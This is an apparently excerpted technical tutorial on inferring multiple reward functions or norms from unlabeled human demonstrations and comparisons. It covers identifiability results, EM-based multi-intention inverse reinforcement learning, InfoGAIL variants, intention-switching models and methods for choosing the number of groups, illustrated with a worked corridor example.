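Observing more strangers makes the 62% more precise, but only repeated observations of the same person show how the habits behind it vary. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, studied this for people who compare language models. They wanted to rank the models by average utility across users, without sorting users into types. They found that as the gap between two models shrinks, the same user has to repeat the comparison more times on the same task, however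 many users take part.

A simple method that estimates each user's utilities and averages them needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. It needs this many because its estimates can be biased. If a user's true utility difference is at the maximum of 1, errors can only lower the estimate, and averaging over more users doesn't remove this bias. Better methods need only on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method needs fewer than this order in the worst case.

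Even a few repeats can be hard to get. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous pairs of model answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, and votes on different tasks don't count as repeats in their model.

Data from many people can help a learner infer whatever those people share. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) assume that everyone judges the similarity of items in the same way but has a different ideal item. If items have d features, the shared way of judging similarity has d(d + 1)/2 unknowns and each person's ideal has d. With 10 features, one person alone would have to supply 65 comparisons, whereas 55 people would need to supply only 11 each. However many people take part, each must still supply at least 10, because other people's answers contain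 no information about that person's ideal. These numbers are minimums because they assume that each comparison shows exactly how much closer one item is to the person's ideal than the other.

Links between observations also matter within a task that has several steps. Suppose two groups of people use a building. Rooms A and B suit the first group and bother the second, while room C does the opposite. A route through A and B bothers the same people twice, but one through B and C bothers everybody once. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that a model can't distinguish these routes if it stores a separate distribution of opinions for each room. It has to keep track of which opinions belong to the same people.

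### What anonymous comparisons leave open

When raters have to choose between two answers, an even split may mean that everyone is undecided and inconsistent, that half the raters firmly prefer each answer, or that nobody has a preference and the form didn't let them say so. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test based on anonymous forced choices can tell these cases apart better than chance. Collecting repeated answers from each rater measures persistent disagreement, and letting raters abstain measures how many have no preference. In their simulations, a rule for choosing how to treat each disagreement was reliable only with both kinds of data. With only anonymous choices, it stayed near chance even with 512 per question.

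Anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average reward of each answer either, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Many developers would be satisfied with that average, even without knowing the groups. In one of the paper's examples, 90% of raters prefer answer 2 by half a unit of reward, and the other 10% find answer 2 offensive and prefer answer 1 by 10.5 units. On average, answer 1 is better by 0.6 units. But raters choose answer 2 about 56% of the time, the same rate as if everybody preferred it by 0.24 units.

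One proof shows that no algorithm can reliably rank answers by average reward from a fixed number of comparisons. If everyone's rewards in any population are multiplied by ten, and indifferent people are added until the original raters are a tenth of the total, the average rewards stay the same but nine-tenths of the comparisons become coin flips. With a larger multiplier and correspondingly more indifferent people, nearly all of them do. The algorithm would have to produce the right ranking from those coin flips, whatever that ranking was. Standard training methods instead recover the Borda count ranking, which depends on how often each answer beats the others.

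Two labels from the same person are already enough for an improvement. Let Δ be the difference in reward between two answers for one rater, Δ̄ its average over raters, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) the Bradley–Terry probability. The share of raters who choose the better-liked answer is then approximately

σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) Var(Δ)

Standard methods omit the second term, which is a good approximation only when raters mostly agree. The term can't be estimated from anonymous data, which give one number for two unknowns, Δ̄ and Var(Δ). Pairs of labels from the same rater show how much choice probabilities vary between raters, by the same reasoning as with two passes. Dividing that variance by σ′(Δ̄)² gives an estimate of Var(Δ). The two labels can be for different questions, because Shirali and colleagues train a model on many such pairs to predict how one rater would answer the same question twice.

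In a simulation with three equally common types, the correction moved the system away from a compromise response and toward the two responses with the highest average reward. But the correction is an approximation, and it can make an estimate worse. In the corridor, the true average weight for passing on the right is 0.51. The uncorrected estimate is 0.49, and the correction would change it to about 0.55.

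### Rankings and other exceptions

Even anonymous answers can reveal the groups if people rank several items, because each ranking is a series of choices known to come from the same person. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, in which a person picks their top item with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks again in the same way from the remaining items until none are left.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that K types are not identifiable from rankings of 2K − 1 or fewer items, and that two types are identifiable from four. Ranking four items takes three successive choices, the same number as in the corridor. For larger numbers of types, they prove a weaker property, generic identifiability, which allows exceptions so rare that parameters drawn at random would almost never hit one. A mixture of K types ranking n items, with n at least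 6, has this property if

K ≤ ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is the factorial. Six items are therefore enough for two types and eight for six.

This result casts doubt on at least one published analysis. Zhao and colleagues discuss an earlier study that used rankings of five candidates to find four voting blocs in an Irish election. Four types aren't identifiable from five items, and the generic result doesn't apply to so few, so quite different blocs might fit the votes equally well.

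In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) applied the bound to robots. They had people rank trajectories, such as different ways of putting a banana on a shelf, without recording who gave which ranking. They chose rankings because, in general, pairwise comparisons can fail to separate the types, though there are exceptions when the designer knows that there are exactly two.

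Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two Bradley–Terry types are generically identifiable from anonymous pairwise comparisons if there are at least five items. Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of pairs suggests why it takes five. Each type has one fewer unknown reward than there are items, because only differences matter, and the split between the types is one more unknown. Four items give seven unknowns but only six pairs, while five give nine unknowns and ten pairs. If people choose the best of three items at a time, four items are enough.

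Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, reports that when there are only three items, two equally common types can always be identified from choices between pairs and among all three, but types with unequal shares sometimes can't. Tang also proves that such failures occur only for a negligible set of parameters.

These exceptions don't contradict the impossibility proof, because they assume unlimited data, while Shirali and colleagues ask for a number of comparisons that suffices for every population with the same average rewards. The exceptions also rely on both types following the formula exactly, so an unsuspected third group could make the results wrong without any warning. They also don't help in the corridor, where left and right are the only pair.

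### Different rewards for the same behavior

Suppose the robot has sorted its traces correctly and fitted a reward function to each group. The two functions may look quite different, and may differ by more than an added constant, even if the groups behave identically.

For example, one function may give people 0.85 for passing on the right, while the other gives the same 0.85, plus 5 for stepping up to a notice board and −5 for leaving it. Anyone who visits the board on the way to the elevator also has to leave it, so the 5 and −5 cancel. Both functions therefore give each complete trace the same total and predict the same behavior. Someone who compared only the weights would wrongly conclude that the second group values visiting notice boards.

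Assumptions about reliability have a similar effect. A weight of 0.85 with a reliability β of 1 predicts 70% right passes, and so does a weight of 1.7 with a β of 0.5.

Comparing groups by the probabilities they give to the same set of traces is therefore safer than comparing them by their reward weights. If the probabilities agree, the traces provide no evidence of two norms. The set should include situations where the suspected norms would require different actions.

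### What to record, and the privacy cost

Most of these problems are much easier to prevent during recording than to repair afterwards. A designer who suspects that there are several norms should record:

- a code for each demonstrator that stays the same from one trace to the next
- at least 2K − 1 choices per person on separate occasions, where K is the largest number of types worth looking for
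- the circumstances of each choice, including obstacles and the options that were open
- outcomes that fit neither side, such as stopping to let the other person choose
- objections and other sanctions, with the codes of the people who made them
- some of the same people in more than one place

Linking traces to people reduces their privacy. A list of times and places can identify someone without a name, for example if only one person leaves an office at six every evening. A person's type may also be sensitive if its norm is associated with a religion or country of origin. Members of small groups are the easiest to identify.

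Linking only some of the data would reduce the privacy risk. Saravanan and colleagues have in mind a design where most labels stay anonymous and a smaller set of repeated ones is used for calibration. The robot could also delete the links early. To estimate the two types in the corridor, it needs only the number of people with zero, one, two and three left passes, so it could count each person's left passes, erase their code after the third pass and keep the four totals. But then nobody could later check whether a cart had been in the way.

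## Fitting a mixture of demonstrator types

Suppose the robot has watched 100 people pass three times each and counted each person's left passes. It could fit a separate reward function to each group if it had a record of who followed which norm, and it could infer each person's probable norm if it had the two reward functions. It has neither, so it has to guess one, use the guess to estimate the other, and alternate until the estimates stop changing.

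### Expectation-maximization

This back-and-forth is expectation-maximization, or EM. Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin described it in 1977 as a general method for incomplete data, and Babeş-Vroman and colleagues introduced it to IRL in 2011. They had surveillance in mind, and thought that inferring what each person was trying to do would help a system tell normal from threatening behavior. At a train station, for example, some people buy tickets and go to their trains, while others stand around waiting to pick someone up.

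EM looks for the population shares π_k and reward weights w_k that make the whole record most probable. This means maximizing

L = Σ_i log Σ_k π_k P_k(τ_i)

where τ_i is the i-th trace and P_k is the model for type k. The sum inside the logarithm makes this hard to do directly, because the best weights for one type depend on the weights of all the others. EM gets around the problem by dividing each trace among the types. It starts from a guess and then repeats three calculations, which Shah and colleagues write out for the maximum-entropy model:

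1. The responsibility of type k for trace i is γ_ik = π_k P_k(τ_i) / Σ_j π_j P_j(τ_i). This is Bayes' rule, with the current shares as the starting probabilities.
2. The new share π_k is the average of γ_ik over all traces.
3. The reward weights w_k move in the direction Σ_i γ_ik [φ(τ_i) − E_k(φ)], where φ(τ_i) is the list of feature counts in trace i and E_k(φ) is the average list that type k's current model predicts.

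The third calculation fits a maximum-entropy reward function in the usual way, except that a trace with a responsibility of 0.1 counts a tenth as much as a trace with a responsibility of 1. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues model each choice in a trace instead of the trace as a whole, so their P_k(τ) is the product of the action probabilities. The rest of the procedure is the same.

If each person follows one norm, τ_i should contain everything the robot has seen person i do. In the corridor, a person's three passes therefore share one responsibility.

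### One iteration in the corridor

Suppose the first guess is that half the people belong to each type, and that the right type passes on the left 20% of the time and the left type 60%. If someone passes on the left twice and on the right once, the probability of those passes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 under the left type and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 under the right type. The shares are equal, so the left type's responsibility for that person is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.032), or 0.82.

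| Left passes out of three | People | Responsibility of the left type | People credited to the left type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 0.11 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 39 | 0.43 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.82 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.96 | 8.7 |

The last column adds up to 48.1 people, so the left type's new share is 0.48. These 48.1 people account for 144.4 passes, 82.0 of them on the left, so the type's new left-pass rate is 0.57. The other 51.9 people account for 155.6 passes, 32.0 of them on the left, so the right type's new left-pass rate is 0.21.

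The reward update leads to the same rates. Under the first guess, the left type's model predicts that 40% of its passes, or 57.8, will be on the right, but 62.4 of the recorded passes on the right are assigned to it. The gradient is the difference, 4.6, so the left type's reward weight for passing on the right rises from −0.41 to −0.27, at which point the model predicts 43%. The right type's weight falls from 1.39 to 1.35.

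### Why overlapping types take so long

The true left share is 20%, so one iteration has moved the estimate two of the thirty percentage points needed. The estimate of the left type's rate has moved away from the true value of 70%, from 60% to 57%.

Progress slows further near the correct answer, where each iteration removes only about 0.7% of the remaining error. Halving the error then takes about 94 iterations, and getting the share to within one percentage point takes several hundred. If the two types passed on the left 5% and 95% of the time, nearly all the responsibilities would be close to 0 or 1, and a few iterations would be enough.

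Convergence is slow because three passes give so little evidence of each person's type. EM gives each person substantial weight in both types, so it fits each type partly to the other's members and its estimates are too close together. These estimates then produce equally uncertain responsibilities in the next round.

The estimates from the first iteration also fit the data almost as well as the true values do, making the 100 people's counts about three-quarters as probable. A program that stops when the fit barely improves may therefore report two groups of nearly equal size.

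Babeş-Vroman and colleagues ran EM for only ten iterations, which was enough because their types were far apart. In one test, two simulated experts crossed a five-by-five grid with puddles in the middle. One always avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. EM received five unlabeled traces from the first expert and seven from the second. After one iteration, it had correctly sorted a trace that went around the puddles and one that went through them. It gave a third, more ambiguous trace a probability of 0.3 of coming from the expert who avoided puddles.

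They allowed for five types, although there were only two, because the true number would not normally be known. EM returned two distinct ways of behaving and three copies. The copies did no harm here, but they show that the number of types EM returns is not evidence of how many there are.

For the simulated highway, they allowed for six types and tried seven methods of inferring rewards inside EM. The two methods that maximize the probability of the traces, their own method and maximum-entropy IRL, worked best for the new driver.

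### How a small group gets absorbed

In the first iteration, right-norm people outweigh the twenty left-norm people even within the left type. EM assigns the type a total weight of 48.1 people, and only 15.5 of that comes from people who follow the left norm. The other 32.6 comes from partial assignments of right-norm people who had a lapse or two, which pull the type's left-pass rate down to 57%.

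If only five of the 100 people followed the left norm, the same first guess would give the left type a share of 43% and a left-pass rate of 50%. Left-norm people would make up about 9% of that type. Anyone who stopped at this point would conclude that nearly half the population has no norm about sides, and would miss the five people who follow the left norm.

EM can still find such a group, given enough people and enough iterations, because the responsibilities preserve the uncertainty about each person's type. Some programs save time by assigning each person wholly to the most probable type, which is much worse for minorities. Even with the true shares and rates, someone with two left passes has only a 37% chance of following the left norm, so they would be assigned to the right-norm type, as would anyone with fewer left passes. That would put 13 of the 20 left-norm people in the wrong group.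 The left-norm type would consist of the nine people who passed on the left every time, two of whom follow the right norm, so the minority would appear smaller and stricter than it is. If five people followed the left norm, even three left passes would give a probability of only 40%, and the left-norm type would be empty.

### Starting from a rough grouping

The result of EM also depends on its starting values. If both types start with the same left-pass rate, each responsibility equals the type's share, so both rates become 38%, which is the pooled norm, and later iterations leave them there.

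Tasks with more features have many other places to get stuck. Snoswell and colleagues found that EM often settled on solutions that fitted the traces almost as well as the best one but recovered the groups and rewards much less accurately. Their method, LiMIIRL, gives EM a better start in three steps:

1. Describe each trace by its feature counts and cluster the traces, for example with k-means, which puts each trace in the cluster with the nearest average.
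2. Use the clusters' sizes as the first guess at the population shares.
3. Use each cluster's average feature counts as its first reward weights, or fit a reward function to the cluster.

EM then runs as usual. Averages make sensible reward weights because people who seek something out tend to have a lot of it in their traces.

Snoswell and colleagues prove that this start is good if the types are far enough apart. In their terms, a trace τ separates two sets of traces, A and B, by a margin m if

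φ(τ) · (φ(a) − φ(b)) ≥ m

for every a in A and b in B. The dot multiplies matching features and adds up the results, so the condition means that τ resembles every trace in A more than any trace in B. The theorem assumes that each type's typical traces lie close together and separate one another from all other types' traces by a positive margin d. It allows a minority of atypical traces, and it assumes that a fraction of at least 1 − δ of every cluster consists of typical traces of the right type. The responsibilities of the average trace then change in the next round of EM by less than

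ε = 2δ + (1 − δ) · 2(K − 1) / (β + K − 1)

where β grows roughly exponentially with d. With two types, δ = 0.05 and β = 99, ε is about 0.12, on a scale where moving a trace completely from one type to the other counts as 2.

The theorem therefore guarantees that EM will have little left to do, but it assumes that the clusters match the types. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups, because β is proportional to the ratio of two cluster sizes, taken for the least favorable pair. The corridor doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The best two-cluster split by number of left passes puts the 33 people with two or three left passes in one cluster, and 17 of them follow the right norm.

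Snoswell and colleagues tested LiMIIRL on a simulated map with lanes of different terrain, such as water, dirt and grass. Each of the three demonstrator types preferred one terrain, and 10% of moves went in a random direction. The results below are averages over 100 maps with 100 traces each. The last two columns show how far the groups differ from the true ones and how much reward an agent would lose by following the learned rewards. Lower is better for both.

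| Start | Iterations | Error in groups | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| k-means, average features | 5.1 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| k-means, fitted rewards | 3.4 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| No EM, true labels given | – | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The warm start did about as well as knowing the labels. The fit to new traces hardly differed between the starts, so a designer who checked only the fit would not have noticed the poorer groupings.

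On real taxi trips in Porto, starting from fitted rewards cut the average number of iterations from 3.3 to 1.2 and saved about 130 minutes, but the fit was no better and the learned rewards were largely similar. Starting from average features took longer than a random start, which Snoswell and colleagues attribute to the overlap between groups. One type, which preferred higher speed limits, seemed to cover 85–90% of the drivers, and the others differed in the districts and kinds of road they favored. Snoswell and colleagues note that a driver may take the faster or cheaper route because the passenger asked for it, so these may be types of trip rather than types of driver.

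They also tested groups of unequal size. The k-means start still worked well, but a start with soft clusters, which let a trace belong partly to several clusters, was particularly sensitive to the imbalance. The k-means result is encouraging for minorities, but in the most uneven mix they tried with three types, the smallest group still had about 18% of the traces, so the result is not evidence about groups as small as 2%.

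### Codes that an observer can read back from behavior

Clustering by features requires a designer who can list the features. When the traces are camera images, that is hard. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, let neural networks learn both the features and the types. They start from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an imitator against a discriminator D, as multi-strategy reward distillation does. In InfoGAIL, the imitator also receives a random code c at the start of each run and keeps it until the end. Another network, Q, looks at the imitator's behavior and guesses the code. The imitator and Q minimize, and D maximizes,

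E_imitator(log D) + E_demo(log(1 − D)) − λ₁ [ E(log Q(c | τ)) + H(c) ] − λ₂ H(imitator)

D is the estimated probability that an action came from the imitator, H is entropy, and the two λ's are weights. The bracketed term is a lower bound on how much the behavior reveals about the code. It rewards the imitator when each code produces recognizable behavior, while D keeps that behavior close to what people do. Without this term, the imitator could ignore the code and behave the same way every time. After training, Q can also estimate which code fits a person's trace, as responsibilities do in EM.

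The test resembled the corridor example. In a racing simulator, a person gave 80 unlabeled demonstrations of overtaking another car, some on the left and some on the right. InfoGAIL learned one code for each side, and Q assigned 81.9% of individual moments to the correct code. K-means reached 55.4%, barely above chance, which suggests that LiMIIRL's warm start would not have helped without better features. A neural network trained with the true labels reached 90.8%.

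Plain GAIL overtook on the right, then suddenly swung to the left once it was past the other car. Its discriminator evaluated each moment separately, so the imitator could score well by matching most moments of both maneuvers without ever overtaking on the left.

InfoGAIL's weakness is that the designer fixes the shares of the codes in advance, usually as equal. In the corridor, 62% of all passes are on the right. With two equally common codes, the imitator can best match this rate and make the code easy to guess by passing on the right 100% of the time under one code and 24% under the other, though nobody in the corridor behaves in either way.

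*Ess-InfoGAIL*, by Fu, Tang and colleagues, therefore lets the shares change during training. Drawing a code is normally an all-or-nothing choice, which provides no information about how to adjust the probabilities. The method adds random noise to the logarithm of each share and turns the results into a smooth mixture of codes, so that a small change in a share has a small effect on behavior. It also uses labels for between 0.5% and 2% of the data to tie the codes to distinctions that matter to the designer. In a simulation with four kinds of circular path, two of them rare, InfoGAIL had trouble separating the four, while Ess-InfoGAIL reproduced them all.

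Labels could help with norms too, since the robot's designers could ask a few people in the corridor which side they consider proper. But asking 2% of the people there would mean asking only two, and if the designers pick those two at random, there is a 64% chance that neither follows the left norm. It would be better to ask some of the people who often pass on the left.

### People who switch intentions

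All the methods so far give each trace a single type. Now suppose the 100 people in the corridor are all alike. On a given day, each has an 80% chance of heading for the elevator, in which case they pass on the right 70% of the time. Otherwise they head for the stairs and pass on the left 70% of the time.

If the robot sees all three of each person's passes on the same day, it will count 28 people with no left passes, 39 with one, 24 with two and 9 with three. Eighty right-norm and twenty left-norm people would produce the same counts, so EM will find two groups of people although the difference is between two kinds of day. If each of a person's passes were on a different day, the counts would be 24, 44, 27 and 5, the same as for people who all pass on the right 62% of the time, and EM would no longer find the false groups.

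Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, point out that the methods for clustering demonstrations assume one intention per episode. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, lets the intention change at any step, following a Markov chain in which the probability of the next intention depends only on the current one. EM calculates a responsibility for each step, using what happened before and after it. To update the probability of switching from one intention to another, it divides the expected number of such switches by the expected number of steps, excluding the last, spent in the first intention. Finally, it fits a reward function to each intention, giving more weight to the steps that probably belong to it.

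If someone passes three times on the right and then three times on the left, a model with fixed types gives this person a 50% chance of belonging to each type. If the model instead lets the intention change with a probability of 10% between passes, the probabilities of the "right" intention on the six passes are 0.76, 0.74, 0.64, 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24, and the whole sequence is 1.7 times as probable as under fixed types.

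Zhu and colleagues applied the method to mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations, one of which had water. From 200 traces of thirsty mice, it learned one intention that led straight to the water and another that led back to the entrance. The first dominated early in the traces and the second later. From 207 traces of mice that were not short of water, it learned an intention to explore and another to go home. A researcher who clustered whole traces could easily have mistaken these phases for different types of mice.

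In another dataset, nine mice chose between two spouts, and the side with water switched from time to time. Zhu and colleagues settled on a model with three intentions. The mice chose correctly 86% of the time while exploiting what they had learned, 64% while disengaged and 56% while exploring. A single pooled model would have given an accuracy of 74%, without showing that the same mouse alternates between more and less accurate stretches.

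A Markov chain has no memory beyond the current intention, so it can't represent someone who gives up after the fourth obstacle. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the chain with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the trace so far from one step to the next. At step i, the network gives each intention k a weight f_k, and the responsibility is

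f_k P_k(a_i | s_i) / Σ_j f_j P_j(a_i | s_i)

where P_k(a_i | s_i) is the probability of action a_i in situation s_i under intention k. They tested this on a simulated agent whose chance of giving up on its goal rose by 15 percentage points with each barrier it hit, to a maximum of 90%. The table shows the errors in the value of the learned behavior for each intention.

| Model | Pursuing the goal | Giving up |
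|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, two intentions | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Markov chain, two intentions | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One intention, same reward method | 2.06 | 6.74 |

The model with one intention did best on the goal intention and worst on the intention to give up. Pooling improved results for the intention every trace began with and worsened them for the other, just as it can favor a majority norm over a minority one.

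On 238 labyrinth traces, the recurrent model also predicted the mice's moves better than an earlier model that uses a fixed number of past steps. Its average log-likelihood per move was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the earlier model, which corresponds to typical probabilities of 52% and 48% for the move the mouse made. The comparison may overstate the recurrent model's advantage, because its input at each step includes the action it has to predict.

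Human demonstrations also show evidence of switching. Sheng and colleagues' model divided traces of people operating a robot arm by remote control into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. Islam found that letting rewards change within a trace gave better predictions than keeping them fixed on one dataset from students and three from hospitals.

These intentions are not norms. A person who grasps a cup and then carries it has moved to the next part of a task but may still be following the same rules about cups. A system that learns norms therefore needs two levels, with intentions that can change from step to step and a norm that stays with the person. To estimate the norm, the system again needs traces linked by person. Snoswell and colleagues describe a method that has such links and sorts agents instead of traces. Their warm start made no significant difference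 with this method. One explanation they suggest is that knowing who produced each trace had already made the sorting easier.

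## Choosing the number of groups and testing whether they are real

EM returns as many types as the designer asks for. In Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' test with puddles, the surplus types were easy to recognize as copies, but noisier data can produce extra types that look real. Suppose nobody in the corridor follows a left norm, and each of the 100 people passes on the right 62% of the time. If each person is observed three times, about five will pass on the left every time. A program required to return a second group may well propose these five and have them accepted by a designer who worries about overlooking minorities.

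Adding a second type of demonstrator can clearly improve the fit even if that type has no norm of its own, because its members may share only a shortcut or an obstacle. The designer therefore has to find out how many types the data support and then, separately, what the members of each type have in common.

### Held-out and penalized likelihood

Adding a type never makes the best possible fit to the training traces worse, since the new type can be identical to an old one. We therefore can't use that fit to decide when to stop adding types. One remedy is to hold some traces back, fit models with one, two, three or more types to the rest, and see which model makes the held-back traces most probable. A type that captures only accidents in the training traces won't help predict the held-back ones.

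When the types overlap, this comparison is noisy. In the corridor, the two true types make a new person's three passes only 1.7% more probable, on average, than the pooled norm does. Even if a robot knew both types exactly, they would do worse than the pooled norm in about one out of five new samples of 100 people. The score also gives little information about who belongs together, since good and bad groupings predicted new traces almost equally well in LiMIIRL's tests.

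Penalized likelihood uses all the traces for fitting and subtracts a charge for every parameter. The best-known version is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), one of the options that Snoswell and colleagues suggest for setting the number of types. It selects the model with the highest value of

log L − (p/2) log n

where L is the probability of the data under the best fit, p is the number of parameters and n is the number of people. One type in the corridor has a single parameter, its rate of left passes. Two types have three parameters, because the model also needs their shares. With 100 people, the second type must therefore raise log L by log 100, or 4.6. The expected counts raise it by only 1.7, so BIC would choose one pooled norm although there are two. It would take about 340 people for BIC to choose two.

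If only 5% of people followed the left norm, it would take about 4,000 people with three passes each. A group of 100 people with a dozen passes each would also be enough, with a tenth as many passes in total.

BIC's penalty for adding a type is larger in models with more features. Snoswell and colleagues described taxi routes by 24 features, so each further type would add 24 reward weights and a share. With 1,000 traces, the penalty would be about 86 in log-likelihood. To offset this, a type with only five traces would have to make each of them about 30 million times as probable. That can happen on a long trip if the types differ strongly, because small advantages at many turns multiply, but not if the difference is subtle. BIC will therefore often merge a small group into a larger one.

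### Letting the number of types grow

For the taxis, Snoswell and colleagues used a clustering method instead of BIC. The method, which estimates the number of clusters itself, gave an estimate of about three from the feature counts, and they then ran EM with three types. Other researchers have built this kind of estimate into IRL.

Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Choi and Kim with an early version from 2012. It used a Dirichlet process mixture, a model with no upper limit on the number of types. Such a model needs a prior, a rule for how probable each grouping is before anyone looks at the behavior. The usual rule is the Chinese restaurant process. If M − 1 traces already have types, the probabilities for the next one are

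P(existing type k) = M_k / (M − 1 + α)

P(new type) = α / (M − 1 + α)

where M_k is the number of traces already in type k. The concentration parameter α sets how readily new types appear. The name comes from a picture of customers who tend to join crowded tables but sometimes start a new one.

The method multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability of the trace under that type, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 94 people in the corridor belong to the right type and five to the left type, α is 1, and the hundredth person passes on the left three times. The rule alone gives 94% for the right type, 5% for the left type and 1% for a new one. Three left passes have a probability of 0.027 under the right type and 0.343 under the left type. Under a new type, whose rate of left passes could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability is 0.25. The final probabilities are 56%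 for the right type, 38% for the left type and 6% for a new type.

In Choi and Kim's method, each reward function was a weighted sum of features. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, combined a rule of this kind with EM and added a resampling step to avoid creating too many unlikely clusters. They also point out that several clusters may mean that a feature is missing, and that adding it to the model might explain all the traces better. In the corridor, the missing feature could be the delivery cart.

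Bighashdel and colleagues replaced the weighted sums with a neural network in which all types share the first layers and each type has its own last layer. Their program visits the traces in turn, draws a type for each at random from probabilities like those above, and deletes any type left with no traces. They tested it on a simulated grid with two colors of objects and between one and six true reward functions. Versions that fixed the number of types at two or five imitated the demonstrators worse when that number was wrong, while versions that adapted the number were less sensitive to the true one.

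The designer still has to choose α. With three true reward functions, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Higher values produced more types and lower values fewer, and both made imitation worse. Every reward function had 16 demonstrations, so the test didn't include a rare type.

### Why these models find too many groups

Dirichlet process mixtures tend to overestimate the number of groups. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) fitted a mixture of bell curves to data from a single bell curve. As the amount of data grows, the model's probability that there is only one group goes to 0 instead of 1. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), they proved for a wide range of models that the probability of the true number doesn't converge to 1. The proof covers counts such as the number of left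 passes out of three.

They explain the problem by the sizes of the groups that the prior favors. If the model divides n people into two groups, the prior probability that the first group has a members is proportional to

1 / (a(n − a))

With 100 people, a first group of one person is 25 times as probable as a first group of 50. When the model divides them into two groups, the smaller group has five people or fewer 45% of the time. The model therefore applies very little penalty for splitting off one unusual person, however much data it has.

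This makes the method more sensitive to small groups than BIC, but it also means that finding a small group is weak evidence that the group is real. Miller and Harrison note that researchers often ignore tiny clusters when counting. In the corridor, ignoring clusters of fewer than ten people would remove the false groups, but it would also remove a real left norm that only five people follow.

In practice, Dirichlet process mixtures may overestimate the number of groups only modestly. In simulations and gene expression data, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, found that the overestimate was limited in finite samples. They found a larger problem when the model was wrong about what a single group looks like. The estimates could then be considerably too high, even for a model with a prior directly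 on the number of groups, which would otherwise find the true number given enough data.

Models of behavior are likely to be wrong in this way. The corridor model assumes that everyone who follows the keep-right norm passes on the right exactly 70% of the time. If their rates ranged from 60% to 80%, then with a long enough record, the model would add a type for the more careful people and another for the less careful, then split those again. Each new type would describe some people's behavior more accurately, but all these people would still be following the same norm.

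Chaumeny and colleagues cite a proof that giving α a prior of its own can make the estimated number of clusters converge to the true number. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) takes a procedure that merges surplus clusters after fitting and extends it to more models. But merging has the same drawback as ignoring small clusters, because with limited data a real group of five may look like a surplus cluster.

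### Sorting the traces before learning rewards

In all these methods, the grouping depends on the reward functions, so an error in one can spoil the other. Mone separates the two tasks in a method called Contrastive Multi-Intention IRL, or CoMI-IRL, which has three steps:

1. A neural network turns each trace into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar traces close together.
2. A graph links each trace to its nearest neighbors, and the method reads the groups off the graph.
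3. An ordinary IRL method for a single expert learns one reward function for each group.

To train the network, Mone passes every trace through it twice while randomly switching off some of its units. This gives two slightly different embeddings, z and z′, of the same trace. The main part of the training minimizes

−log [ exp(sim(z, z′)/ρ) / Σ_j exp(sim(z, z_j)/ρ) ]

where sim measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, ρ is a constant, and the sum runs over z′ and the embeddings of other traces. The result is small when z is close to z′ and far from the rest. Other parts of the training bring short segments of a trace close to the whole.

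If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece is a group. Otherwise, an algorithm looks for sets of traces with many links to each other and few to other traces. The designer doesn't specify the number of groups. Mone sets the details of the graph by looking for groups that stay stable across levels of resolution.

Mone tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations of each mode of behavior and five random seeds. Reacher (an arm) and Pusher (an arm that moves a cylinder) each had six possible goals. Walker, Hopper and Half-cheetah each had three modes: moving forward, moving backward and balancing.

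The main comparison was with Ess-InfoGAIL, Fu and colleagues' method, which gives each type a code and needs a few labels. Mone simulated a wrong number of types by leaving out the labels of some modes or duplicating labels. The scores below measure agreement with the true modes, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

| Method | Reacher (6) | Pusher (6) | Walker (3) | Hopper (3) | Half-cheetah (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
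| Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 types | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, 6 types | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, 12 types | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Graph only, no embedding | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| CoMI-IRL | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

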